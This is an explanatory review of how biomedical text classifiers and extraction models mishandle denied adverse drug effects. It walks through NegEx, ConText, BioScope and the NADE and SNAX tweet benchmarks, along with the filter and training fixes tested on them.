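# Negation errors in biomedical text classifiers: how denied adverse effects are misread and how to test for it

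## How software finds adverse drug events, and how a text can deny one

An adverse drug event (ADE) is harm caused by taking a drug, such as a rash after an antibiotic or bleeding on a blood thinner. Drug companies, hospitals and regulators use software to look for ADEs in tweets, doctors' notes, case reports and journal articles. Much of that text mentions an effect only to say that it did not happen. For example, "No nausea on the new dose" names a side effect but reports no harm. Software makes a negation error if it treats that sentence as a report of nausea, or if it discards "I can't keep food down since the new dose" because of the word "can't".

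Papers on text software often use ADE and "adverse drug reaction" as synonyms, though their formal definitions differ. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines an ADE as harm from exposure to a medication, including harm from overdoses and other mistakes as well as harm at the correct dose. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in effect since March 2026, defines the broader term "adverse event" as any unfavourable occurrence in a patient exposed to a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. It uses "adverse drug reaction" only when a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. These distinctions matter mostly when a writer reports an event but denies that the drug caused it.

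### Why anyone searches free text

Adverse drug events (ADEs) account for nearly 700,000 emergency department visits and 100,000 hospitalizations a year in the United States, according to PSNet. Trials before approval cannot catch all of them, because the patients who later take a drug are more numerous and varied than the trial's volunteers, take it for longer, and combine it with other drugs. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for harm after they reach the market, therefore depends on reports. *Increasing Adverse Drug Events extraction robustness on social media* (Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that over 90% of the ADEs patients complain of never reach the official systems.

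The reports that do arrive are still a lot to read. The US regulator, the FDA, processed about 6 million adverse event reports a year across seven databases, on products from drugs and vaccines to cosmetics and pet food, before it began to merge them into one system in March 2026. Hospital staff, by contrast, report too little. A July 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, gives an estimate that voluntary incident reports capture 5 to 10% of events. The rest may be in clinical notes, where someone has to find them. *Identifying Adverse Drug Events in Clinical Text Using Fine-Tuned Clinical Language Models* (Kopacheva, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) points out that Sweden has no routine automated method for finding them.

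Companies look for ADEs partly because they have legal duties to do so. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, they should screen the websites and apps they run themselves. They are not expected to screen other people's platforms, but if they choose to analyse posts there, they must record any ADE they come across. Under these rules, a company should not report an event as a case if a journal article's author explicitly states that it was not associated with the drug.

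### Classifiers and extraction models

A classifier gives a whole text one label, here "ADE" (adverse drug event) or "no ADE". An extraction model marks the words that name the ADE. *Detecting Adverse Drug Events in Social Media* (Guellil, Berrachedi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 studies, illustrates both tasks with a tweet about quetiapine, an antipsychotic. The tweet's writer complains that "when i take it for the first few hours i slur my words". A classifier should return "ADE". An extraction model should return "slur", which another program can then map to "Slurred speech" in a standard medical dictionary.

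Extraction models usually tag each word: B if it begins an ADE mention, I if it continues one, and O if it lies outside. In "i slur my words" the tags are O, B, O, O. In another tweet in the review, the writer blames the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for a stomach that "is a cement mixer". That mention spans several words, so it is tagged with a B followed by several I's. Classifiers and extraction models often work in sequence, with the classifier selecting promising texts and the extraction model tagging them. The order can also be reversed. Kopacheva and colleagues extracted drugs, symptoms and the links between them from hospital notes, then used the result to label each note as containing an ADE or not.

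Most of the models in this literature began as general language models. BERT, the most common, was trained to fill in hidden words in text from books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that uses examples people have labelled for one task and adjusts the model to produce those labels. Kopacheva and colleagues started from a Swedish BERT already trained on about 2 million patient notes and fine-tuned it with 395 notes that a physician had annotated. They used 70% of the 395 notes for training, 10% for choosing settings, and 20% as a held-out test set for the final score. The held-out test shows whether a model has done more than memorise its training examples. But the test notes come from the same collection as the training notes, so a phrasing that is rare in the training set will probably be rare in the test set too.

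Newer large language models can do the same jobs from a written instruction, with or without fine-tuning. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviews 83 studies of these models and lists low specificity as a common limitation, meaning that they too often flag text that reports no adverse drug event.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is an ADE that the model flags but the text doesn't report, and a false negative is an ADE in the text that the model misses. Suppose we run a classifier on 1,000 tweets, of which 100 report an ADE. It flags 120 tweets, and 80 of those do report an ADE. The other 40 are false positives, and the 20 ADE tweets it missed are false negatives.

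- Precision, the share of the model's reports that are right: 80 / (80 + 40) = 0.67
- Recall, the share of real reports that the model finds: 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

Plain accuracy would be 94%, which sounds better than it is, since a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

Suppose that ten of the 900 harmless tweets are denials of the "no nausea" type and that the classifier got all ten wrong. Fixing only these errors would reduce the false positives from 40 to 30 and raise F1 from 0.73 to 0.76. In this example, getting every denial wrong lowers F1 by three or four points, and nobody could tell from the F1 alone that denials were the cause.

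For extraction models the unit is the mention, so one tweet can produce several errors. There is also the matter of near misses, such as a model that marks "stomach" where the annotator marked the whole phrase about the cement mixer. Scaboro and colleagues give half credit for an overlap of this kind:

Precision = (exact + 0.5 × partial) / (exact + partial + false positives)

Recall = (exact + 0.5 × partial) / (exact + partial + false negatives)

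With six exact matches, two partial ones, four false positives and two misses, precision is 7/12, or 0.58, and recall is 7/10.

### Cue, scope and the forms of denial

In the sentence "No nausea on metformin, but the headaches are awful," the negation cue is "no", the word that expresses the negation. Its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to, includes "nausea" and ends before "but". So "nausea" is a negated mention and "headaches" is an affirmed one. A classifier should label the sentence "ADE", and an extraction model should mark only "headaches".

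The cue is easy enough to find, but it is harder to work out what it negates and whether that amounts to denying an ADE. The table gives the forms that matter most for drug safety. The examples on Humira, metoprolol and saxagliptin are real tweets from NADE and SNAX, two collections for testing how extraction models handle denied side effects. The Adderall tweet is also real, but the annotators who searched for denials rejected it. The sleep example comes from *NADE* (Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the first collection. The other examples are made up.

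| Form | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Effect denied | "No pain no inflammation" (after a Humira shot) | no ADE |
| Drug negated | "But I'm not on adderall and I am feasting" | no ADE |
| Causal link denied | "Metoprolol is NOT known to cause hypokalemia" | no ADE |
| Negation elsewhere in the sentence | "I'm not going back on citalopram, it made me sick" | ADE |
| Effect worded as a negation | "After taking this drug I cannot sleep anymore" | ADE |
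| One negation over a list | "No rash, itching or swelling on amoxicillin" | no ADE, for all three effects |
| Negative prefix | "Afebrile after the second vaccine dose" | no ADE |
| Speculation | A "possible link" between saxagliptin and heart failure | no ADE in SNAX; depends on the purpose |

Humira is meant to relieve the pain and inflammation of rheumatoid arthritis, so the tweet's author is arguably praising the drug rather than denying a side effect. The label is "no ADE" on either reading. In the Adderall tweet, the "not" applies to the drug rather than the feasting. The tweet contains a negation but doesn't deny an ADE, which is why the annotators did not select it.

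The metoprolol tweet denies a general link between the blood-pressure drug and low potassium, and mentions no patient. A patient could also write "I did get a rash, but it wasn't the amoxicillin", which describes an adverse event but not an ADE. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, a spontaneously reported event counts as a suspected reaction even if the reporter never mentions a cause, so software that processes these reports has to distinguish "not caused by" from no comment on the cause.

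A negation that applies to something other than the adverse effect can appear in text with either label. In another tweet that the SNAX annotators rejected, the writer has seen so much Tamiflu, a flu medicine, that "I'm not even surprised I'm shivering". The "not" applies to the surprise, and the shivering is real. The tweet is labelled "no ADE" because the writer never claims to have taken the drug, not because of the negation. A model that relied on the "not" would label this tweet correctly but misclassify the citalopram sentence in the table.

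Many ADEs are losses, such as loss of sleep, appetite or feeling in the fingers, so writers often word them as negations. To deny such an effect, a writer has to negate it a second time. For example, the volunteers who wrote artificial denials for SNAX turned a quetiapine user's tweet, "i'm not sleeping!", into "there's no way I'm not sleeping". Counting negation cues does not help here, because the denial has more of them than the report. Prefixes pose a similar problem within a single word. "Afebrile" denies a fever, but "unsteady since starting diazepam" reports an effect.

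Speculation presents an effect as possible rather than as a fact. SNAX counts any ADE that a model extracts from a speculative tweet as a false positive. This is reasonable for a benchmark of factual statements, but pharmacovigilance relies on reports of suspected effects. Regulators want to hear from a patient who writes "I think these pills gave me a rash." The rule is easier to justify for the saxagliptin tweet, which relays news of an investigation and doesn't describe an identifiable patient.

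Clinical software often records these distinctions as an assertion status for each mention: affirmed, negated, possible, hypothetical ("stop the tablets if a rash appears"), or about someone other than the patient ("mother had hives on penicillin"). Which mentions should count depends on the user. The mother's hives do not belong in the patient's list of reactions, but a safety database could record them as a report about her.

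### Two opposite errors

An extraction model may mark "hypokalemia" in the metoprolol tweet as an ADE, and a reviewer then receives a false positive from someone who wrote to rule the effect out. An obvious fix is to add a second program that marks the scope of each negation, and to delete every ADE mention that overlaps a marked scope. Here the model returns "hypokalemia" and the second program returns "NOT known to cause hypokalemia", so the mention is deleted. Scaboro and colleagues tried this in both papers.

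The same filter can also remove a true report. In "I cannot sleep anymore", a negation program marks the same words that name the effect, so the filter deletes a correct finding of insomnia. Scaboro and colleagues found that their filters removed false positives but lowered recall, particularly for ADEs that contain a negation. A classifier without a filter can make the same mistake if it learned in training to associate "not" with the label "no ADE".

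For social media, Scaboro and colleagues argue in the SNAX paper that false positives do more damage than missed events, because a model that misses "no sleep" in one post will find "lack of sleep" or "sleepless night" in another. They accept that this fails for a single patient's record, where other people's reports can't make up for a missed event. Even for tweets, the argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that misses fall more or less at random across wordings. A model that treats negative words as denials will repeatedly miss effects described with such words. "Lack of" and "-less" are also negative expressions, so the model may miss those phrases too.

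Most ADE collections cannot be used to measure how often either error occurs. Guellil and colleagues found that most classification studies use two labels, ADE and no ADE, with denials labeled "no ADE" along with texts that mention no effect. Denials are also scarce in these collections because the people who assembled them were not looking for denials. "No nausea on metformin" thus has the same label as "picked up my metformin today", and a model can score well on "no ADE" by correctly classifying texts like the second, even if it misreads denials.

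## NegEx and later methods for detecting negation in clinical text

Hospital notes contain many denials, though collections of tweets may contain few. A doctor who suspects pneumonia writes "no fever" because the absence of a fever is also evidence. A search for "fever" that ignores the "no" will return many patients who never had one. NegEx, the best-known program for detecting these denials, is simple enough to run by hand. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues built it at the University of Pittsburgh for discharge summaries, which doctors dictate when a patient leaves hospital, and described it in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (2001).

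### How NegEx works

NegEx does not look for symptoms itself. Another program first searches each sentence for findings and diseases from the Unified Medical Language System, a large vocabulary of medical terms, and replaces each one with a code. "Chest pain" thus becomes a single token. The program also removes all punctuation. NegEx then decides which of the coded findings the sentence negates, using 35 phrases in three lists:

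- 23 phrases that negate a finding after them, such as "no", "denies", "without" and "no evidence of"
- 2 phrases that negate a finding before them: "unlikely" and "declined"
- 10 phrases that look like negations but do not reliably rule out a finding, such as "gram negative" (a class of bacteria), "without difficulty" and "not rule out"

NegEx ignores a "no" or "not" that belongs to a phrase on the third list. Any other cue negates every finding in the same sentence that is separated from it by at most five tokens (words or coded findings). The 2001 version sets no other limit on a cue's scope. Later versions also end the scope at words such as "but".

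Suppose the first program has marked the symptoms in "She denied any nausea or vomiting on metformin." The cue is "denied". One token separates it from "nausea" and three from "vomiting", so NegEx correctly negates both.

NegEx misreads "No nausea on metformin, but the headaches are awful." Exactly five tokens ("nausea", "on", "metformin", "but" and "the") separate "no" from "headaches", so NegEx negates the headaches along with the nausea and misses the only ADE in the sentence. If the patient had written "but the new headaches", the sixth token would have put "headaches" outside NegEx's range, and NegEx would have been right by chance.

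For "I cannot sleep anymore", the result depends on what the first program marked. It may well mark nothing, because a vocabulary of diagnoses is more likely to list "insomnia" than "cannot sleep", leaving NegEx nothing to classify. If it marks "cannot sleep" as one finding, "cannot" is part of the finding, and NegEx correctly leaves it affirmed. If it marks only "sleep", the output won't identify insomnia. NegEx would report sleep as present, because "cannot" is not on the 2001 list, and would report it as absent if the patient had written "I do not sleep anymore".

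### The 2001 evaluation

Chapman and colleagues compiled their lists by reading about 1,500 discharge summaries from two intensive care units. They then drew 1,000 test sentences from another 560 summaries. Half of the sentences contained a NegEx phrase. Three physicians judged the 1,235 findings and diseases in these sentences and called 728 present, 343 absent and 164 ambiguous. Two physicians who read the same 200 sentences disagreed about only one term.

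The baseline was a cruder program that the university had used for two years. It searched for a few cues, such as "no", "not" and "without", and marked everything from the cue to the end of the sentence as negated.

| Measure | NegEx | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of absent findings that the program negates | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Specificity: share of other findings that it leaves alone | 94.5% | 85.3% |
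| Positive predictive value: share of its negations that are right | 84.5% | 68.4% |
| Negative predictive value: share of findings it leaves alone that are not absent | 91.7% | 93.0% |

In this table, a "positive" is a negation, so false positives and false negatives are reversed when the goal is to find ADEs. The percentages correspond to 267 absent findings that NegEx correctly negated, 76 that it missed and 49 findings that it negated wrongly. In an ADE search, the 76 would be false positives, and the 49 are potential false negatives.

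The baseline's reported sensitivity of 88.3% appears to be an error. It covers only the 500 sentences with a NegEx phrase and leaves out 19 absent findings in the other 500. The paper's counts give about 83% over all 1,000 sentences, so NegEx's better precision came with a smaller loss of sensitivity than the published comparison suggests.

Three phrases, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", produced 82% of the correct negations, which explains how such a short list could do so well. "Not" was much less reliable, correct in only 14 of 24 cases. Chapman and colleagues illustrate the problem with "We did not treat the infection" and "We did not detect an infection". The grammar is nearly the same, but only the first patient has an infection. "Versus" was wrong all 16 times, because "pneumonia versus bronchitis" expresses doubt between two diagnoses without denying either. Without "versus",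 the positive predictive value would have been 89%.

In the original study, NegEx missed several denials of bleeding because its list of false negations included "no further", while the physicians read "no further bleeding" as absence. The physicians had been told to judge the current visit, so their reading was correct. These errors matter more for drug safety than they did in that study, because a patient on a blood thinner who has "no further bleeding" has bled, and a safety database needs to record that event.

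### ConText: when, and to whom

*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended NegEx's use of trigger phrases to detect whether a finding is hypothetical, historical or about someone other than the patient. It assumes that each finding is affirmed, recent and the patient's own unless a trigger phrase changes one of these values. "No" marks a finding as negated, "father" assigns a condition to someone else, and "if" marks the fever in "Patient should return if she develops fever" as hypothetical. Other phrases mark a finding as historical, which means it began at least 14 days before the visit.

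ConText also replaces NegEx's five-word window with a scope that runs to the end of the sentence, unless a word such as "but" or "however" ends it earlier. This change handles the headaches in the metformin sentence correctly and covers long lists of denied symptoms that NegEx cut off after five tokens. However, in "has not been on steroids for his asthma", ConText negated the asthma, although "not" applies to the steroids. The old window would have allowed the same error, because exactly five words separate "not" from "asthma".

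ConText reached 97% precision and 97% recall for negation on 90 emergency department reports, which contained 1,620 mentions of clinical conditions, nearly half of them negated. It found only 67% of the historical conditions. Only eight conditions belonged to someone other than the patient, and ConText found four of them. The negation score overstates how well ConText handles negation, because the test covered only 55 conditions relevant to respiratory illness, and another program had already converted words like "afebrile" into a negated fever before ConText processed them.

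### BioScope: learning cues and scopes from examples

NegEx and ConText use handwritten rules. The alternative is to train a model on a large body of text in which people have marked the negations. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) provides more than 20,000 sentences for this purpose, from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. Two linguists marked each cue and its scope, and a third settled their disagreements. The annotators kept the cue as short as possible and the scope as long as the grammar allowed. In a report of a kidney "without hydronephrosis" (swelling caused by trapped urine), the cue is "without" and the scope is the whole phrase.

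A model can learn to label each word as a negation cue or not, then label the words around each cue as inside or outside its scope. *ContextD*, a paper on Dutch clinical records, describes an early system of this type that got 71% of negation scopes in BioScope's clinical texts exactly right, and a successor that reached 88%. Even people don't always agree on scopes. In the radiology reports, the two linguists' agreement on complete scopes had an F1 score of only 76%.

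BioScope's annotators marked negation by grammar rather than by what a sentence meant for a patient, so a model can reproduce their annotation perfectly and still mark "cannot sleep anymore" the same way as a denied side effect.

The corpus also provided early evidence that a model trained on one kind of text may not work well on another. The linguists marked "or" as a sign of speculation in 98% of its occurrences in the radiology reports, where it usually separates possible diagnoses, but in only 9% of its occurrences in the abstracts.

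### High scores that do not travel

By 2014 so many systems had reported F1 scores above 90% that many developers considered clinical negation a solved problem. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, argued that each system was good mainly on the text it had been built for. They ran an unmodified version of NegEx on four collections of labelled clinical text, and compared it with a model that learned from labelled examples. The collections were:

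- SHARP: radiology and breast cancer notes
- i2b2: mostly discharge summaries
- MiPACQ: clinical notes, encyclopedia articles and doctors' questions
- NegEx Test Set: 2,376 sentences from six types of Pittsburgh report

| F1 score (%) | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx Test Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx, unmodified | 62.3 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 95.3 |
| Model trained on the other three collections | 79.0 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
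| Model trained on the same collection | 93.5 | 93.6 | 73.6 | not available |

NegEx scored 33 points lower on SHARP than on its own collection. A model that learned from examples still needed some from the collection it would be used on. More data from other collections did not make up for lacking these, since a model trained on a fifth of the i2b2 examples did about as well on outside text as one trained on all of them. The choice of outside data did matter a great deal. On the NegEx Test Set, a model trained on i2b2 scored 95.4% and one trained on MiPACQ scored 59.3%. Wu and colleagues could not find a property of the collections that predicted such differences.

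Some of the drop may come from the labels. The i2b2 annotators counted "afebrile" as a negated fever and the others did not, so a program can lose points for following a different convention. Two of the test sets are also small, with 48 and 158 negated terms, so their scores are imprecise. Still, anyone who installs a negation program in a new hospital faces the same unfamiliar wording and conventions, so the published score is a poor guide to how well it will work there. All four collections consist of medical prose, and patients' tweets differ from them more than they differ from one another.

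Later work supports the advice to adapt the program to local text. *Applying Natural Language Processing to Textual Data From Clinical Data Warehouses* (2023), a systematic review, reports an F1 of about 0.90 for rule-based methods but notes that they often need customising. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2024) describes ConText as widely adopted and reports no clear evidence that statistical methods outperform it. This understates the case for statistical methods where labelled local text exists, as the bottom row of the table shows. Rules that process one sentence at a time are also at a disadvantage when the context spans several sentences. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* (2023) gives this as one reason for preferring BERT to NegEx for radiology reports.

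### Putting the question to large language models

Large language models can attempt the task without phrase lists or training on local examples. In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 95 of them on 87 tasks built from clinical text in nine languages. In one task, ClinicalNotes-UPMC, the model must decide whether a short piece of clinical text affirms or negates a finding. The material appears to be the NegEx Test Set, with 229 items used for testing. If it is, even a very good result would show little progress, because unmodified NegEx had already scored 95.3% on that set.

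The best BRIDGE average for text classification without worked examples was 70.9, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That average combines negation with much harder problems, such as predicting from a summary whether a patient will die, so it doesn't measure how often the model misreads negation. The models were released between 2023 and September 2025 and are a generation or more old by now.

### Why it is easier to detect negation than to respect it

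NegEx, ConText and the BRIDGE task all isolate one decision, which in the metformin sentence would be whether the nausea is affirmed or negated. Posing that question already draws attention to the word "no" in the sentence. An extraction model gets only the sentence and an instruction to mark ADEs. It has to find both symptoms, work out whether the writer blames the drug, and leave out the nausea, although the instruction doesn't mention negation.

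Negation errors also affect scores differently in the two kinds of test. About 21% of the marked terms in the NegEx Test Set are negated, so a program that ignored negation would identify none of the negated terms and score an F1 of zero. In the earlier example of 1,000 tweets, a classifier that got all ten denials wrong lost only three or four points.

A system can detect negation correctly and still assign the wrong ADE label. "I cannot sleep anymore" contains a negation but reports a symptom, and "no further bleeding" implies that the patient bled earlier. Scaboro and colleagues ran NegEx after an ADE model on tweets, which makes negation detection a separate step again but doesn't determine whether the patient had an adverse event.

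These are reasons to expect a gap, but the studies above do not measure it. The 2,093 test items in BRIDGE's ADE classification task come from case reports, so a lower score there could reflect the different text. A fair comparison would give a model the same denial twice, once asking about the negation and once only telling it to find ADEs.

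## NADE and SNAX, tests built from tweets that deny a side effect

In NADE and SNAX, a model's only task is to mark the ADEs in tweets. Some of the tweets deny an effect, so anything the model marks as an ADE in them is a false positive. Scaboro and colleagues published NADE in November 2021. A year later they added tweets that speculate about an effect and called the result SNAX, for "Speculations and Negations for ADE eXtraction". They also tried two ways to repair the models. Both reduced false positives but made the models miss more real ADEs.

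### Finding real denials

The tweets came from Social Media Mining for Health (SMM4H), a workshop that releases labelled tweets every year for teams to compete on. Its 2019 and 2020 classification data contained 24,857 different tweets labelled "no ADE". Some of these were bound to deny a side effect, but the label did not show which.

Reading all 24,857 tweets would have taken too long, so Scaboro and colleagues kept only those that contained a negation cue from the BioScope corpus, such as "none", "missing" or "no longer". This left 3,897 tweets. Four volunteers read them and decided whether the negation referred to an ADE and whether the tweet really denied it. They kept a tweet only if all four agreed.

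Only 73 tweets passed, under 2% of those the volunteers read and 0.3% of the original collection. The real share of denials must be somewhat higher, because the cue search and the unanimity rule both discard some, but denials still seem to be rare. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates* (MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues, 2024), two annotators checked 1,000 randomly chosen tweets from related data and found one example of negation.

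For SNAX, Scaboro and colleagues added speculation cues to the search and read about 4,000 tweets. Most matches were irrelevant, such as a joke that a hockey commentator "may need a #lozenge" after a game. They kept 73 speculative tweets, by coincidence the same number as the denials.

### Writing artificial denials

Seventy-three denials are too few to both train and test a model. The volunteers therefore rewrote 260 tweets that report an ADE to make each one deny it, changing as little as possible. For example, "fluoxetine, got me going crazy" became "fluoxetine, didn't get me going crazy". They could use longer phrases where adding a cue word was not enough. Each volunteer reviewed the others' edits, and they threw out seven tweets they could not agree on, leaving 253.

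In SNAX, the same 260 tweets yielded 251 denials and 227 speculative versions. For example, "#restlesslegs #quetiapine" became the denial "no #restlesslegs for me on #quetiapine" and the speculation "really possible #restlesslegs with #quetiapine?" Speculation was harder to write convincingly, and the volunteers failed to agree on 33 of the speculative edits but only nine of the denials.

The remaining tweets came from SMM4H's 2019 data for extraction models, a set of 2,276 tweets that each mention a drug. Annotators marked the words that name an ADE in 1,300 of them.

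| Tweets | ADE | No ADE | Denied | Speculative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADE, training | 842 | 785 | 253 | none | 1,880 |
| NADE, test | 200 | 195 | 73 | none | 468 |
| SNAX, training | 846 | 778 | 251 | 227 | 2,102 |
| SNAX, test | 200 | 194 | 73 | 73 | 540 |

All the artificial denials are in the training sets, and all the real ones are in the test sets. A model may learn quirks of the volunteers' editing during training, but those quirks will not help it with real tweets, so any improvement on the test sets should reflect something more general.

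### How often the models marked a denied effect

Scaboro and colleagues tested three models on NADE: BERT, a general-purpose model; SpanBERT, a variant trained to fill in sequences of hidden words; and PubMedBERT, which was trained on biomedical papers. All three were at the top of the SMM4H extraction leaderboard at the time. SNAX added EnDR-BERT, which had extra training on drug reviews and had done well in the 2020 competition. In the first experiment, the models were trained only on the ADE and no-ADE tweets, as extraction models normally are. The scores are averages over five training runs, so the false positive counts contain decimals.

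BERT produced 73.4 false positives on the 73 denials, about 1.0 per tweet, and 42.6 on the 195 tweets without an ADE, about 0.2 per tweet. The next table gives these rates for every model.

| False positives per tweet | Denied | Speculative | No ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, NADE | 1.01 | not tested | 0.22 |
| PubMedBERT, NADE | 0.92 | not tested | 0.21 |
| SpanBERT, NADE | 1.38 | not tested | 0.41 |
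| BERT, SNAX | 1.01 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| PubMedBERT, SNAX | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| SpanBERT, SNAX | 1.24 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| EnDR-BERT, SNAX | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.23 |

The published counts don't show what share of the denials each model got wrong, because a model can make more than one error in a tweet. For example, a model that marks both "pain" and "inflammation" in the Humira tweet makes two errors. BERT averaged one false positive per denial, but it may have made two in some tweets and none in others.

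The comparison with ordinary tweets also exaggerates the effect of negation, because many of those tweets name no effect that a model could mark. Tweets that report an ADE are a better comparison. BERT's precision on NADE was 50.15%, with 161.2 false positives in total, which implies at least 162 full or partial matches with real ADEs. In the 200 tweets that report an ADE, BERT made those matches and 46 false positives, so it marked at least 208 spans (runs of words tagged as one ADE), or a little over one per tweet. It marked about one per tweet in the denials too. The two groups may differ in how many effects they name, and 208 is only a minimum, but the figures are consistent with BERT mostly ignoring the negation.

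Speculation is a weakness for all four models, though a smaller one than negation. Per tweet, they made two to three times as many errors on speculative tweets as on ordinary tweets with no ADE. EnDR-BERT, for example, made 46.2 errors on the 73 speculative tweets and 45.0 on the 194 ordinary ones. Scaboro and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of tweet cause about equal trouble, but they compare total false positives without adjusting for the number of tweets.

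### Two repairs

The first repair is the overlap filter, which deletes any marked ADE that shares text with a negated scope. Let B(t) be the set of spans that the extraction model marks in a tweet t, and let N(t) be the set of spans that a separate negation program marks as negated. The filter returns:

{ b in B(t) such that b ∩ n = ∅ for every n in N(t) }

*Negation detection for robust Adverse Drug Event extraction from social media texts* (Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an example text. The extraction model returns "headache", "clot" and "arm pain", and the negation program returns "no headache" and "no clot". The filter deletes "headache" and "clot" because they overlap a negation, and leaves "arm pain".

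The NADE and SNAX papers tested two negation programs, NegEx and a BERT model that the researchers trained to mark negated scopes. The training data was 3,190 sentences from BioScope, of which 2,801 contained a negation. The NADE paper calls this model BERTneg, and the SNAX paper calls it NegB.

The second repair changes the extraction model itself, so it needs no second program when in use. Scaboro and colleagues added the edited denials to the training set with no ADE marked in them. In "didn't get me going crazy", for example, every word has the tag O, including "going crazy".

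The table shows the results on NADE, with NegEx as the filter and all 253 edited denials as the extra training data. Precision, recall and F1 are percentages, with half credit for partial matches.

| Model | Repair | False positives, all tweets | False positives, denials | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 161.2 | 73.4 | 50.15 | 65.60 | 56.78 |
| BERT | filter | 106.4 | 24.4 | 55.59 | 58.03 | 56.73 |
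| BERT | training | 101.6 | 23.2 | 58.85 | 63.86 | 61.21 |
| BERT | both | 91.6 | 13.6 | 58.65 | 58.03 | 58.29 |
| PubMedBERT | none | 144.2 | 67.4 | 53.24 | 67.41 | 59.47 |
| PubMedBERT | filter | 93.4 | 23.8 | 59.21 | 59.76 | 59.47 |
| PubMedBERT | training | 84.2 | 19.0 | 63.28 | 63.33 | 63.20 |
| PubMedBERT | both | 76.6 | 12.6 | 63.24 | 58.29 | 60.58 |
| SpanBERT | none | 245.6 | 100.8 | 43.65 | 73.28 | 54.61 |
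| SpanBERT | filter | 170.8 | 38.6 | 48.65 | 65.04 | 55.55 |
| SpanBERT | training | 179.8 | 65.2 | 48.52 | 68.76 | 56.85 |
| SpanBERT | both | 136.4 | 27.6 | 51.63 | 61.29 | 55.98 |

For BERT and PubMedBERT, training works better than the filter. It removes slightly more false positives on the denials and loses fewer real ADEs. The filter removes about two thirds of the errors on denials, but the F1 of both models hardly changes because lower recall cancels the gain in precision.

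Using both repairs gives the fewest false positives but a lower F1 than training alone. The trained model already leaves most denied effects unmarked, so the filter has fewer errors to remove, but it still deletes real ADEs.

SpanBERT is a partial exception, because training removed only about a third of its errors on denials, while the filter removed more than 60%. Training still gave the higher F1 because it preserved more recall.

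### Why the filter loses real ADEs

The filter only deletes spans, so it cannot raise recall. With NegEx, it lowered recall by 7.6 to 8.2 points, depending on the model. For BERT, this meant losing roughly one in nine of the ADEs it had found. Scaboro and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to ADEs that contain a negation, such as "I cannot sleep anymore".

A negation program can also delete a real ADE when it extends the scope of a negation too far. In "I'm not going back on citalopram, it made me sick", a program that carried the scope of "not" past the comma would delete "sick". Scaboro and colleagues do not count how many of the lost ADEs contained a negation and how many were only near one. Better scope detection would recover only the second kind.

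BERTneg reduced recall less than NegEx did, by 4.8 to 5.9 points, but it left more errors. BERT averaged 39.2 false positives on the denials with BERTneg, against 24.4 with NegEx. With BERTneg, BERT's precision was 54.37%, its recall 60.70% and its F1 57.30. Scaboro and colleagues attribute the difference to NegEx applying its phrases by brute force, while BERTneg takes account of context.

The filter would probably do worse on an ordinary stream of tweets than on NADE. Denials make up 16% of the test set and produce 46% of BERT's false positives. In the 24,857 tweets the denials came from, the same error rates would give about 73 false positives from the known denials and about 5,400 from everything else. The filter barely affects the second group, reducing BERT's false positives on NADE's ordinary no-ADE tweets only from 42.6 to 40.4. Recall depends only on the tweets that report an ADE,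 so the filter would still lower it by the full 7.6 points.

This estimate is rough, since the 195 ordinary test tweets may not be typical and the cue search missed some denials. But even with ten times as many denials, they would account for only about 12% of the false positives from no-ADE tweets. A team that processes tweets in bulk would lose one in nine real reports for a small gain in precision.

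### What the edited tweets add to training

In ordinary training data, the words for a side effect nearly always appear in tweets that report one, so a model can do well without handling negation. A tweet edited to deny a side effect breaks this pattern because it names the effect but has no ADE to mark.

Scaboro and colleagues tested whether the benefit came just from having more training data. They added 100 ordinary no-ADE tweets instead of denials, and performance did not change. This makes sense, since the training set already had 785 such tweets and another 100 would add little. They concluded that the improvement came from the nature of the edited tweets, not the size of the training set.

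The conclusion is probably right, but the check was too small to establish it for all three models. The next table shows why by listing the false positives on the 73 denials as the number of edited tweets in training increases.

| Edited denials added | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 253 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.4 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 42.4 | 29.0 | 23.2 |
| PubMedBERT | 67.4 | 57.0 | 40.4 | 29.6 | 22.2 | 19.0 |
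| SpanBERT | 100.8 | 79.2 | 95.4 | 59.2 | 51.6 | 65.2 |

Adding 100 edited denials also barely helped BERT, and its total number of false positives rose from 161.2 to 166.8. For BERT, then, a test with 100 ordinary tweets could not have distinguished between the two explanations. The comparison is informative for PubMedBERT, which had already improved a great deal with 100 denials. Adding 253 ordinary tweets would have been a fairer match. The better evidence is that the improvement was concentrated in the denials, while false positives in the other tweets changed much less, which would not be expected if more data of any kind were enough.

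BERT was still improving when the edited tweets had all been used, so more of them might have helped further. SpanBERT's results go up and down, which suggests that small differences between them mean little.

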